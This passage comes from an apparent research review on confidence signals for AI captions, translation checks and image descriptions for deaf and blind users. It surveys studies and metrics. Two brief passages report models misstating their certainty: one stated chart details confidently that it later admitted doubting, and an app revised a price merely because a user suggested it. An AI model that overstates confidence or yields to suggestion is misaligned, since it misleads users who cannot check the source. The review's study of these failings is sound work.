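A better recogniser makes fewer errors, but that can make the flags worse. In the example, the app flags 54% of the wrong words and 4% of the right ones. Write *e* for the share of words that are wrong and *f* for the share of right words that get a false flag. Then

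precision = (recall × *e*) / (recall × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)).

If the number of wrong words falls from 30 to 10 while recall and *f* stay the same, the app shows about 5 correct flags and 18 false ones, and precision drops to 23%. With only 3 wrong words, it shows fewer than 2 correct flags and 19 false ones, and precision is 8%. The captions now have a tenth as many wrong words, but the reader sees almost as many false alarms as before and reasonably learns to ignore the flags.

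Recall and *f* won't stay exactly the same. A better recogniser may also have better scores, and the designer can lower the threshold to get fewer false flags but miss more errors. In Kuhn and colleagues' results, the more accurate services did not have clearly lower precision, but the researchers had picked the best threshold for every transcript. To keep precision at 48% with 10 wrong words and the same recall, the app would have to cut its false flags from 4% of right words to 1.3%, so the signal has to improve about as fast as the captions to stay equally useful.

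### Estimating the quality of a translation

Quality estimation uses a model to judge a translation against its source, without a correct translation to compare it with. It needs only the two texts, so an app can run it on the output of any translator.

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, by Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), describes the two main designs. MetricX-25, which was trained on translations that people had rated, takes the texts and outputs a single quality score. GemSpanEval instead lists the wrong passages, called error spans, with a category and severity for each. Where needed, it also quotes some surrounding text so that the app can locate the right "not" in a sentence that has more than one. A designer can also ask a general-purpose language model to do either job.

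*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports an annual competition between systems that evaluate translations. In one of its examples, an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A model that scores translations might give this 25%, and a model that marks the words containing errors should mark "I" and "Spanish".

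For error spans, the competition compared the text each system marked with the text a human annotator had marked. GemSpanEval had the best overall result across 16 language pairs, with 28% precision and 11% recall. A second human annotator had 47% precision and 48% recall on the 14 pairs that had one. The texts were deliberately hard to translate, so results may differ for everyday messages. The competition version of GemSpanEval could also use a human translation, which an app would not have, but this seems to have made little difference.

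These figures depend heavily on how errors are counted. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, point out that the competition counted characters, so one long error weighed as much as many short ones, and a lost "not" counted for very little. When they rescored the systems on two of the language pairs, counting every error equally, the best was Qwen3 235b, an open language model, with 17% precision and 31% recall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 21% precision and 19% recall.

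Perrella and colleagues also found that one system ranked last of 13 when they pooled all the errors, but first when they scored each translation separately and averaged the scores. It marked very few errors, and a system that marks nothing gets full credit for every error-free translation. A designer who saw only the second ranking might choose a system that almost never warns users.

Low scores do not always mean the marks are wrong, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. When Perrella and colleagues scored human annotators in the same way on older test sets, the humans had a precision of 30–45% and a recall of 25–45%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was clearly worse than the humans at English to German but about as good at Chinese to English. That model is more than a year old, and a current one may do better. Even so, an app that matched a human annotator would produce many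 marks that another annotator would reject.

Scores for whole passages can reveal gross failures. Lavie and colleagues tested whether systems could find translations that a human had rated below 10 out of 100, often because the output was in the wrong script or dialect. For English to Serbian, GPT-4.1 had an *F1 score* (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 74%, compared with 86% for a second human. For English to Russian, both scored 15% or lower.

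Lavie and colleagues report that current quality estimation systems can give good scores to text that is fluent but unrelated to the source. Readers who cannot check the source miss this kind of error too. Lavie and colleagues also warn against judging a translation system with a metric that its developers used to train it, because the system may have learned to produce whatever scores well on that metric.

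For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) introduced the simpler task of deciding whether a translation is free of errors, yes or no, without a human translation for comparison. The answer is closer to what a reader needs to know than a score or a set of marked passages. However, the standard is strict. Slips in style also count as errors, so a "no" does not necessarily mean that the translation is dangerous.

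### Asking the model how sure it is

An app can prompt a multimodal model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its answer about a photo. This works through any interface. The model generates the score the same way as the rest of its answer, so the score isn't guaranteed to reflect how clearly the photo shows the object.

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs to test whether models signal doubt when they cannot see clearly. Five small open models had to identify an object inside a red box from four options. In the thickest fog, with visibility of about two metres, four of the models did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Their average stated confidence was still between 61% and 100%, and the probabilities they gave their chosen answers averaged 0.68 to 0.84. The fifth model had low confidence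 even on clear photos. When Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models chose it more often as their accuracy fell, so offering this option can reveal doubt that stated confidence does not.

Fog differs from blur or bad framing, and larger models may do better. But a confidence score that stays high on unusable photos gives blind users no warning when they need one.

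In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on ten benchmarks. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 0.43 for the smaller version and 0.40 for the larger, so stated confidence was off by about 40 percentage points on average. After extra training to improve calibration, the error fell to 0.12 and 0.08.

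They also measured how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Chance would give 0.50. The two versions scored 0.54 and 0.56 before the extra training and about 0.77 after it. Most of the benchmarks cover mathematics and diagrams, but A-OKVQA asks about everyday photographs. On that benchmark, the smaller version had a calibration error of only 0.02 before any extra training, yet it scored just 0.58 on this measure. A designer who checked only calibration would have approved a confidence score that is nearly useless for deciding which answers to doubt.

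Yang and colleagues suspect that the model learns roughly how often it is right on a type of question and repeats that figure without checking the particular answer. Their experiments fit this explanation. Hiding all of the model's reasoning from it before asking for a number should have lowered its confidence further than hiding only part, but its confidence was slightly higher. When the reasoning contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck", confidence before and after the phrase differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. If the same is true of an app that reads medicine labels, "90% sure" may mean that the app reads most labels correctly, which doesn't tell a user whether it has read a smudged one correctly.

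Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) introduced the extra training in *VL-Calibration*. A single confidence score doesn't show whether a model might have misread the picture or read it correctly and then reasoned badly, so their method trains the model to give separate scores for its reading and its reasoning. To estimate how far an answer rests on the picture, they alter the image and measure how much the model's output changes. If it hardly changes, the model was probably relying on what such pictures usually show. This makes sense for labels, where most errors are misreadings. However, Yang and colleagues found that even after this training, confidence responded only weakly when they put a false detail into the model's description of the picture.

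### Comparing repeated answers

An app can also send the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If five runs give a dose of 100 mg three times and 200 mg twice, the agreement is 60%, which is a reason to doubt both readings. This method works without access to the model's probabilities, but five runs cost five times as much and may keep the user waiting. The model must also generate its answers with some randomness, because otherwise all five may be identical whether or not they are right.

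Agreement is easy to measure for a dose or a product name. For a longer description, another model has to check whether "a dog asleep on a couch" and "a brown dog on a sofa" agree, and that model can also make mistakes.

Repeated answers, like repeated photos, cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Using several different models helps if they fail on different inputs. Kuhn and colleagues note that combining models improves confidence estimates for some tasks, but that the estimates still get worse on material unlike the training data.

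### The test a signal should pass first

Before showing a signal to users, the designer should test it on outputs from real use that someone with access to the source has checked. The designer sets the threshold on one part of these outputs, then measures precision and recall on the rest without changing it. Omissions count as missed errors. The test needs a fair number of flags. If precision is 48% on 34 flags, the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 65%. With 400 flags, the margin shrinks to about 5 points either way.

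The precision a signal needs depends on the harm from acting on a wrong output (W) and the harm from rejecting a right one (R). Rejecting flagged outputs does more good than harm when P × W is greater than (1 − P) × R, where P is the precision. At a precision of 48%, W has to be only slightly larger than R. At 23% it has to be more than three times as large, and at 8% more than eleven times.

Designers should measure the signal's recall on harmful errors that users don't catch unaided. A signal that flags an obvious error like "dot corn" but misses a wrong dose adds little, even if its overall recall is high. The signal should also work better than a simple rule that needs no confidence score, such as telling users to check every dose with a pharmacist.

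How accurate the marks must be depends on the task. Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) gave translators marks of varying accuracy, some of them simulated, and concluded in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output* that the marks began to help at an F1 score of about 80%. The nine caption services in the study by Kuhn and colleagues had average F1 scores between 33% and 55%. Shenoy's translators could read both languages and dismiss a false mark in seconds, so people who cannot check the source may well need more accurate marks.

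The designer has to repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, because a new model can shift all the scores and leave the old threshold flagging far too much or almost nothing.

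## Marking doubtful words in captions

A designer whose confidence scores pass this test still has to decide what caption readers will see. The usual idea is to change how low-scoring words look so that readers know which ones to doubt. But noticing a mark and deciding what to do about it takes attention, and caption readers have little to spare. A caption typically shows one or two lines for two to four seconds (Kafle, Yeung and Huenerfauth, 2019, *Evaluating the Benefit of Highlighting Key Words in Captions*). In that time, a deaf student watching an online lecture also has to look at the slides and the lecturer, whereas a hearing student can look at the slides while listening.

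In *Time Spent Viewing Captions on Television Programs*, Jensema, Danturthi and Burch (1999) tracked the eyes of 23 deaf viewers, who spent about 84% of their viewing time on the captions and 14% on the picture. If a lecturer speaks 148 words a minute, a student who puzzles over an underlined word for two seconds falls about five words behind. Working out the right word from the words around it is even harder for people who find written English difficult. The 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants in the study by Kafle and colleagues averaged 82.6 on a literacy test on which the average US adult scores 100.

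### Ways to mark a word

*Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for Captioning One-on-One Meetings* (Berke, Kafle and colleagues, 2017) lists underlining, colour, size, transparency, emoji and removing text among the options for marking doubtful words. More noticeable marks are more distracting. When Kafle and colleagues showed six deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers seven styles, capitals and changes of size were among the most distracting. Italics were among the least distracting, but viewers found them harder to read.

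Deleting doubtful words avoids the clutter of marking them, but it hides the errors, because readers cannot see that a word is missing. If half of the flags are false alarms, the app deletes as many right words as wrong ones. Even a wrong word can be useful, because readers can sometimes guess the right one from it, such as "flower" from "flour".

A designer can also mark the words the system is sure of, for example in bold, and leave the doubtful ones plain. When nine words in ten are right, most of the caption ends up bold, so this makes sense only if the confidence threshold is strict enough that just a few words are marked.

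Marks can also show degrees of doubt. Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, underlined doubtful words in red and used a stronger red for lower confidence. They also marked places where a word might be missing. Their recogniser compared several candidates for each stretch of speech, including the possibility that the speaker had said nothing. If "nothing" won by a small margin, the display showed an underlined gap. Designers can't mark these gaps with a service that returns scores only for the words on the screen.

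### Viewers who wanted colours that had not helped them

*Evaluating Alternatives for Better Deaf Accessibility to Selected Web-Based Multimedia* (Shiver and Wolfe, 2015) tests whether colouring caption words by the speech recogniser's confidence helps deaf viewers understand a video. *Improving Deaf Accessibility to Web-based Multimedia* (Shiver, 2013) gives the full results. Ninety-five deaf and hard-of-hearing people each watched four news stories without sound, each with a different kind of caption, and answered questions taken from school reading tests. In the colour-coded captions, words recognised with high confidence were white and less certain words were darker.

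| Captions | Story | Word error rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, colour-coded | Bears | 20% | 71% |
| Automatic, plain | Eagles | 12% | 69% |
| None | Mushrooms | – | 56% |
| Corrected by hand | Antarctica | 0% | 62% |

Viewers did better with either kind of automatic caption than with none. The difference between colour-coded and plain captions was well within chance.

This is only weak evidence that the colours didn't help. Each kind of caption always went with the same story, so differences between the stories could have hidden the effect of the captions. The colour-coded captions also had more errors than the plain ones, and the colours may have made up for some of them. The strongest reason for doubt is that viewers scored lower with the error-free captions than with either automatic kind. If the experiment couldn't show a benefit from removing every error, it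 was unlikely to show one from marking some of them. Shiver suggests that the error-free captions were hard to read because they lacked punctuation and capitals, or that viewers were tired, since they always saw that story last.

After the colour-coded story, 68 of the 95 viewers disagreed that the colours had helped them understand it. At the end of the session, though, 73 said they would want colours to show possible errors in automatic captions, so at least 46 viewers gave both answers.

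The two answers are compatible. People who are asked whether they want to know which words may be wrong probably imagine colours that mark only the wrong words. The colours in the video showed only the recogniser's confidence, which is a much poorer guide to errors. A designer who asks users whether they want doubtful words marked should therefore expect most of them to say yes, whether or not the available marks would help them.

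Viewers' ratings also seem to count against colour-coding, though they may reflect the story or the formatting as well. The median viewer liked the plain automatic captions and disliked the colour-coded ones, but disliked the error-free captions just as much.

### Why readers preferred plain captions

Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, asked whether deaf people in a meeting with one hearing person would benefit from seeing the confidence scores that captioning software typically hid from its users. Participants watched videos of a simulated business meeting with automatic captions, which had a word error rate of 23.2% in every caption style.

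In a pilot, 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing people tried twelve caption styles, some marking the doubtful words and others the certain ones. The researchers then showed 107 people four styles: plain captions, and captions with the doubtful words italicized, underlined, or in bold yellow.

Participants were interested in the idea of marking doubtful words, but after seeing it they preferred plain captions to all three marked styles. They most often complained that the marks were distracting, since they were already trying to read while watching the other person. Some also preferred the look they knew from television. That preference might fade after a few weeks of use, which a single session can't show.

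Participants also thought the marked captions were less accurate than the plain ones, although the error rates were identical. This would be harmful if it led people to give up on captions that were good enough to use. But these captions had almost one error for every four spoken words, and readers of the plain captions may not have realised how bad they were. In that case, the marks helped readers judge the captions more accurately. Researchers could test this by asking readers how many words they think are wrong and comparing the answers with the true number.

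The study measured people's preferences, but a style that people dislike could still help them follow a conversation. *Eye Movements of Deaf and Hard of Hearing Viewers of Automatic Captions* (Rathbun, Berke and colleagues, 2017), by members of the same group, compared ways of displaying confidence by recording where viewers looked and how they answered questions. Eye movements are hard to interpret on their own, because a long look at an underlined word may mean that the reader has spotted an error or that the underline has held them up for no good reason.

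Researchers disagree about where deaf viewers mostly look. *Gaze Guidance for Captioned Videos for DHH Users* (2020) cites the study by Rathbun and colleagues as evidence that viewers often fixate on the captions. *A Literature Review of Eye Tracking Research in Communication* (Agrawal and Peiris, 2021) concludes that deaf viewers spend more time on the picture than on the text, the opposite of what Jensema and colleagues found for television. The balance probably depends on how fast the captions move and how much is happening in the picture, so designers should test marks on the kind of video or meeting the captions are for.

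### Readers find more of the marked errors and fewer of the rest

Vertanen and Kristensson measured how many errors people found, which neither preferences nor eye movements can show. Sixteen people at a British university read short paragraphs aloud to a speech recogniser. Each paragraph then disappeared, and they clicked on every error they could find in the recogniser's version. Each person did this for 20 paragraphs with red underlining and 20 without. The recogniser's word error rate was 8.5%.

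| | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 81% | 84% |
| Errors with low confidence, which the system underlined | 81% | 92% |
| Errors with high confidence, which it did not visibly underline | 82% | 71% |

Participants found significantly more of the errors that the system underlined (p = .001). They seem to have found fewer of the others, although that evidence is weaker (p = .085). Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that people trusted the underlining and stopped checking the remaining words. Overall, underlining made no significant difference to how many errors participants found or how long they took.

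Taken at face value, the table gives a rough idea of how good the flags have to be. Underlining raised the share found by 11 percentage points for underlined errors and lowered it by 11 points for the rest. If *r* is the recall of the flags, the overall change in percentage points is

11*r* − 11(1 − *r*) = 22*r* − 11.

The change is positive only if the flags mark more than half of the errors. The averages in the table imply a recall of about 62%, which gives a gain of about 3 points. For the nine caption services tested by Kuhn and colleagues, recall ranged from 36% to 64%, so the same formula gives a range from a 3-point loss to a 3-point gain. Those recall figures leave out missing words, so the true range is somewhat worse.

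Deaf caption readers may do worse than the people in the experiment, who had just spoken the text and could compare every word with what they remembered. When nothing was underlined, those participants found high-confidence errors as easily as low-confidence ones. A caption reader has only the context to go by, and wrong words that fit the context can also get high confidence scores. Underlining low-confidence words would then draw readers towards errors they might have noticed anyway and away from errors they were already likely to miss.

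### Why marking important words went better

Deaf viewers accept some kinds of markup. Kafle and colleagues underlined the roughly 15% of words that mattered most to the meaning in captions for online lectures. Thirty deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched nine 90-second clips, some with underlining and some without. On a five-point scale, their average rating for how easy the clips were to follow rose from 3.32 without underlining to 3.90 with it, and their average rating for how well they could identify the important words rose from 3.05 to 4.18. They also reported less mental effort with underlining.

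A likely reason this result differs from the meeting study's is that marking important words can save readers work, while marking doubtful words adds some. Someone who sees an important word underlined only has to read it, and can skim the rest if the lecture gets too fast. Someone who sees a doubtful word underlined has to decide whether it is wrong and, if so, what the speaker really said. The look of the marks can't explain the difference, since the meeting study also tested underlining, and participants there liked it less than plain captions.

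Readers also understand underlining as emphasis without explanation, as Kafle and colleagues note, so underlining a doubtful word emphasizes a word that is more likely than most to be wrong. Wrongly marking a word as doubtful also does more harm than wrongly marking one as important, because the reader may reject something the speaker actually said rather than just waste a glance.

However, the comparison is not quite fair to confidence markup, because three researchers chose the key words by hand, whereas the doubtful words came from a speech recogniser's scores. The lectures were also scripted, so their captions presumably had few errors. Kafle, Dingman and Huenerfauth (2021) tried using Microsoft's text analysis software to choose the key words for a follow-up study, *Deaf and Hard-of-hearing Users Evaluating Designs for Highlighting Key Words*, but its choices were not good enough, so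 people again chose the words. Participants in that study preferred bold to underlining and worried about the effects of highlighting the wrong words. Key-word highlighting might well be less popular if software chose the words.

The evidence for marking key words also consists of viewers' opinions. Kafle and colleagues did not test what viewers in the lecture study had understood. Chen (2024), in *Redesigning Educational Videos for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Learners*, found that guiding learners' eyes and placing essential text centrally made them more satisfied with their learning, but this does not show that they learned more. It would be a mistake to reject confidence markup because it did not improve comprehension and then adopt key-word markup because people liked it.

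### Students who chose their own marks

In a newer trial, deaf students preferred marked captions to plain ones. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues, 2025) describes augmented-reality glasses, developed with a school for deaf students, that show Sinhala captions near the teacher's face. Eight students helped with the design, and most wanted an icon next to a doubtful word. One suggested a red squiggly line like the one word processors use for spelling mistakes.

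Twenty-four students aged 13 to 19 then read captions from five lessons with no marks, italics, bold, an emoticon or a red squiggly line. They ranked the squiggly line first and the emoticon second, with no significant difference between the two, and both came out significantly ahead of plain captions. Students still found every kind of mark more distracting than no mark at all, but the squiggly line and italics distracted them less than bold or the emoticon. (The paper describes the participants in the study by Berke and colleagues as preferring marked captions, but they preferred plain ones.)

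The result may differ partly because these students could act on the marks. One student said in the design interviews that knowing which words were wrong would let them concentrate on lip-reading instead. With captions next to the teacher's mouth, switching to lip-reading takes only a small eye movement. Students who have used a word processor also know the squiggly line as a sign of a mistake, whereas bold or italic type usually signals emphasis.

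There are also reasons to be cautious about these results. After every reading session, the researchers asked the students whether the marks were clear and easy to notice. After five days of these questions, students may have ranked the styles by how visible the marks were, which would have counted against plain captions because they have none. The researchers also prepared the captions in advance, so students were not deciding whether to trust them in a live lesson.

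The confidence threshold is another weak point. The researchers flagged words with a score below 0.995, a value from the study by Berke and colleagues. A threshold chosen for English captions in 2017 may not suit a recent Sinhala recogniser, and the students' rankings don't show whether the flagged words were wrong. The trial shows that students can like confidence markup, but the researchers didn't test whether it improved comprehension.

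### Would better speech recognition change the result?

Defenders of confidence markup can reply that most of this evidence comes from old speech recognisers. At 148 words a minute, a word error rate of 23.2% means about 34 errors a minute, so marking only the wrong words would still have cluttered the meeting captions. On today's best captions, at the 6.9% error rate that Gemini reached in a quiet room in late 2026, such marks would appear only about 10 times a minute. Quite possibly, people who found the old captions distracting would not mind these.

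Caption users still need some kind of help. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that deaf and hard-of-hearing people consistently report serious problems with automatic captions, even though measured accuracy has greatly improved.

Researchers have disagreed about which error rates suit markup best. Shiver suspected that the captions in the colour experiment had too few errors for colours to matter, and proposed testing the colours on worse captions. Vertanen and Kristensson, however, argued that at an error rate of 25%, so much of the text would be underlined that people would ignore the marks and check everything. Both could be right if marks help only at moderate error rates, with enough errors to be worth marking but not so many that people ignore the marks.

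The age of the recognisers doesn't explain the result of the dictation experiment, though. Its error rate of 8.5% is within the range that current systems reach in a quiet room, and underlining still brought no significant overall gain. Age also doesn't explain why hearing people corrected no more errors in Whisper transcripts when Kuhn and colleagues underlined the doubtful words. Better recognition means fewer marks, which may annoy readers less, but readers can rely on the marks only if the confidence scores improve as well.

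A new trial could settle much of this. Deaf viewers would each watch some clips with marks in the current automatic captions and some without, and each clip would be shown both ways to different viewers. The researchers would count the errors each viewer noticed, separately for marked and unmarked words, and ask questions whose answers depend on the misrecognised words. They would also test perfect marks, placed by someone who knows what the speakers said. If even those didn't help, there would be no point in waiting for better confidence scores.

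### Marks on demand or in the transcript

A designer can avoid some of the distraction by showing marks only when the reader asks for them. Captions would normally be plain, and pressing a key would underline the doubtful words in the last few lines. The nearest evidence comes from tools with a different purpose. *Helping Students Keep Up with Real-Time Captions by Pausing and Highlighting* (Lasecki, Kushalnagar and Bigham, 2014) tested two tools with 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing students. In one, students pressed a key before looking away from the captions to highlight the last word they had read, so that they could find their place again. The other let them pause the captions. Both tools improved comprehension scores.

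These highlights had two advantages over confidence marks. They were always right, because the student placed them, and they appeared only when the student wanted them. Confidence marks shown on demand would have only the second advantage. They would also help only readers who already suspect an error, such as those who notice an odd phrase and may press the key. A fluent sentence with a missing "not" gives readers no reason to press it.

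Marks may also work better if they come with extra time. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) studied people who checked speech recognition results by listening to a synthetic voice read the text back. When the voice slowed down only for low-confidence results, people detected errors with 85% accuracy, compared with 76% when it slowed down throughout. Checking took only about 7% longer. A video player could similarly hold a doubtful caption on the screen for longer, although Chen warns that pausing at key moments may affect deaf learners differently from slowing a video evenly. Live captions can't do this without falling behind the speaker.

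In a live conversation, it may be better to mark doubtful words for the speaker and show the deaf reader plain captions. The speaker knows what the words should have been and can repeat or rephrase them. Berke and colleagues planned their meeting captions to give speakers feedback so that they could adjust how they talked. This only works if the speaker keeps checking the screen.

Readers can also check doubtful words in a transcript after the event, when they have time to look at each mark, search the slides for a name or number, and send the speaker a short list of questions. If a marked word turns out to be correct, they have lost a few seconds but haven't missed the next line of captions. In Shiver's study, 44 of the 95 viewers said they would rather read a transcript than watch a video with automatic captions, so many people might be willing to use one. But a transcript comes too late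 for a reader who has to answer a question or make a decision during the meeting, and readers may still stop checking unmarked words. A designer could test for this by putting known errors in marked and unmarked words and counting how many of each kind readers question.

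## Telling blind users how far to trust an image description

A screen reader turns the text on a phone or computer into speech, one word after another. Caption readers can skip past an underlined word, but someone listening to a description has to hear every warning before what comes next. Speech also doesn't convey colour or position on the screen, so a designer has to tell blind users how far to trust a description through extra words, a change in the voice, or a structure such as headings, which screen reader users can jump between.

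A warning lengthens descriptions that are already long, so it is worth including only if it changes what listeners believe or do. In the ten-day study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, participants entered a median of 10 words per interaction with Be My AI and got back a median of 160, which take 48 seconds to hear at 200 words a minute. One woman looking for her TV remote wanted to hear only that it wasn't in the photo, so that she could take the next one sooner. Another participant, who used the app while getting ready to go out, suggested a "hurry button".

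### Warnings that listeners explained away

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, watched six blind Twitter users react to image descriptions, many of which began with a statement of confidence such as "I'm not really sure but I think it's". The researchers set up an account with 14 tweets, each with a picture and a description from Microsoft's image recognition software. Six descriptions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers told participants that a computer had written the descriptions, explained the statements of confidence and warned that some descriptions would be wrong.

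In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged her followers to prove wrong anyone who thought their best days were behind them. The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the description, which began with a statement of low confidence, was of a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the description with the tweet by imagining that the man was old. Although she had told the researchers that she only half trusted the descriptions and normally asked her daughter to look at a picture before sharing it, she said she would probably have shared this one.

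Another tweet, from the New York Times, asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the description said it showed a person holding a tennis racquet. One participant concluded that the picture might show a gay tennis player. Even people who allowed for a mistake expected a small one; another participant said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a beach ball or a badminton racquet.

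Participants heard the warnings. One made fun of the software for only thinking it saw pasta and broccoli, and another called the confidence levels the least useful information he got, saying everyone knows a computer wrote the descriptions. But a warning gives listeners no alternative to what the description has just led them to imagine. People also expect a tweet and its picture to be related, so they look for a connection and usually find one.

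### Stating the chance of being right or wrong

MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether different wording would make people more sceptical. In an online experiment, 100 blind and visually impaired people went through ten tweets with computer-generated descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of stating the software's confidence. For a description with a score of 80%, these were:

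| | Number | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive wording | "There's an 80% chance that's…" | "I'm really confident that's…" |
| Negative wording | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's…" |

Whether the wording was positive or negative made no significant difference to how much people trusted the descriptions overall, which averaged 3.9 out of 5. It did matter for four descriptions that seemed out of place next to their tweets. People who heard negative wording trusted these less than those who heard positive wording (an average of 1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found them less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). Whether people heard numbers or words made no significant difference. MacLeod and colleagues recommend negative wording and leave the choice between numbers and words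 to the designer.

The effect on trust is small (*r* = 0.17, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum). Based on the reported ranks, a randomly chosen rating from the positive group would be higher than one from the other group about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, while 50% would mean that the wording had no effect. The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance (p < .01) suggests, because the test seems to have treated each person's four ratings as coming from four different people.

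Negative wording lowered trust only where something already seemed wrong. For the four descriptions that fitted their tweets, trust did not differ between wordings, and people who heard negative wording found the descriptions slightly more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). MacLeod and colleagues call this pattern ideal, because listeners relied less on the odd descriptions and more on the ones that made sense. But at least two of the four that made sense were wrong. The "bear" in a wildlife photo was two otters, and the "broccoli" in a supermarket's meal photo was basil. Negative wording seems to encourage people to act on suspicions they already have, so it doesn't help them with a wrong description that fits its context.

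The positive and negative wordings also differed in strength. For scores of 25% or lower, the positive version was "I'm only sort of confident" and the negative one was "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is". Three of the four odd descriptions had scores that low, so part of the effect may come from the stronger language. The positive phrase "I'm pretty sure" covered scores from 26% to 60%, so listeners could hear it before a description that was more likely wrong than right. Numbers avoid this problem if they are correct, but the published list gives the skateboarder a 23% chance of being right and a 67% chance of being wrong, which do not add up to 100%.

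### The alligator and the horse

One tweet in the experiment was about a huge alligator that had interrupted a round of golf. The software described the picture as a horse standing on a lush green field, with 98% confidence. Some participants heard that there was a 98% chance of a horse, and those who got the negative version in words heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this." Wording can't make up for an inaccurate confidence score, and a strong phrase makes the error worse.

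Low scores were more reliable than high ones. All four descriptions with scores of 25% or lower were wrong, but so were two of the four with scores of 94% or higher, the horse and the broccoli. The researchers deliberately picked extreme cases, so these counts don't measure how well calibrated the software was. They do show that listeners could have learned something from the scores, but listeners' trust barely varied with them, averaging 2.0 for the high-scoring descriptions and 1.96 for the low-scoring ones.

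The written-out negative warning is 12 words long, longer than the 10-word description that followed it, "a cat sitting on a counter next to a window". The positive version is 4 words long. A designer could save listeners time by adding the negative warning only when the score is low, which would probably also make it more noticeable. That would have added a warning to the descriptions of the skateboarder and the tennis player, but not the horse.

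### Putting the doubt in the right place

In 2017, a description was one short sentence, so one confidence score could cover it. Current models write paragraphs that mix safe claims with risky ones. In a description of a graph, for example, "a bar chart" is probably right even if the price given for the highest bar is wrong. A warning at the start casts doubt on both claims, and a warning on every claim makes a long description much longer. *CANVAS* (2026), which introduces a system that writes and narrates descriptions of artworks, still lists the effect of hedged wording on blind people's trust as something to study.

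Models sometimes hedge without being told to, writing that something "appears to be" a baseball card, and listeners notice. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked blind people to point out unreliable claims. When participants heard only one description, tentative language was the reason for 5 of their 24 objections. One participant judged the description of a graph very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", though it had more factual errors than most of the other descriptions. Before leaving such phrases in, a designer should check that claims with "appears to be" are wrong more often than claims without it. Otherwise, the phrases make listeners doubt claims that are at least as accurate as the rest.

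Users also can't count on a model to hedge when it should. In *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), two models described charts without expressing any uncertainty. When the researcher later asked about confidence, one of them, Claude, listed several points it was unsure of, all of which it had earlier stated with high certainty. So asking can reveal doubts, but users have to think to ask.

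The wording of a follow-up question can also affect how far to trust the answer. In the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, an app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90. When the participant asked whether it was actually $69.99, the app corrected its answer, perhaps only because the participant had suggested the new price. An open question, such as "What is the price?", doesn't give the model an answer to repeat. Sending that question and the photo in a new conversation also keeps the first answer from influencing the second.

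A useful warning also gives a reason. Sakib and colleagues recommend that apps tell users when poor photo quality is the problem, because users otherwise tend to blame themselves for the model's mistakes. A user who hears "The last digit is in shadow" knows which part to doubt and what to change in the next photo. That warning is about as long as a vague one like "I'm not completely sure, but I think". When the photo is too poor to describe at all, the app may do better to refuse.

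### Nine descriptions instead of one

Chen and colleagues tried to show uncertainty without a confidence score. Blind people often run a photo through several apps and look for differences, so the researchers built a prototype that does this for them. It has GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each describe the photo three times. Another model then splits the nine descriptions into single claims and merges them. The prototype produces a merged description, which joins conflicting claims with "or", as in "the chair is red, pink, or magenta". It also produces a summary that lists which claims the models agree on, which they disagree on, and which only some of them mention.

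The researchers tested the prototype with 15 blind and low-vision people and nine images, most of them photos that blind people had taken. The questions included which way to turn a washing machine dial, what pills were in a bottle and whether a shirt matched a pair of trousers. Each participant got a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged version with its summary for the other three. They had up to four minutes per image to name every claim they thought was unreliable, meaning probably false, impossible to verify from the image or a matter of opinion.

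| | Single description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

When participants had a single description, they mostly objected to missing detail, such as the dose in a description of medication. When they had several, they relied almost entirely on inconsistencies to judge them. Inconsistencies accounted for 97 of the 101 claims they flagged in the lists and 112 of the 118 in the merged versions.

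Comparing descriptions can also reveal omissions, which confidence scores for individual words or claims cannot do. One participant often posts photos on social media and asks ChatGPT to choose the best one. With the prototype, he learned from one model's description that a photo was out of focus, and he said he would probably have missed this with ChatGPT alone.

### More flags, but no more exact

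Flagging more claims is an improvement only if the flags are warranted. Chen and colleagues checked the flags against the images and sorted them as follows.

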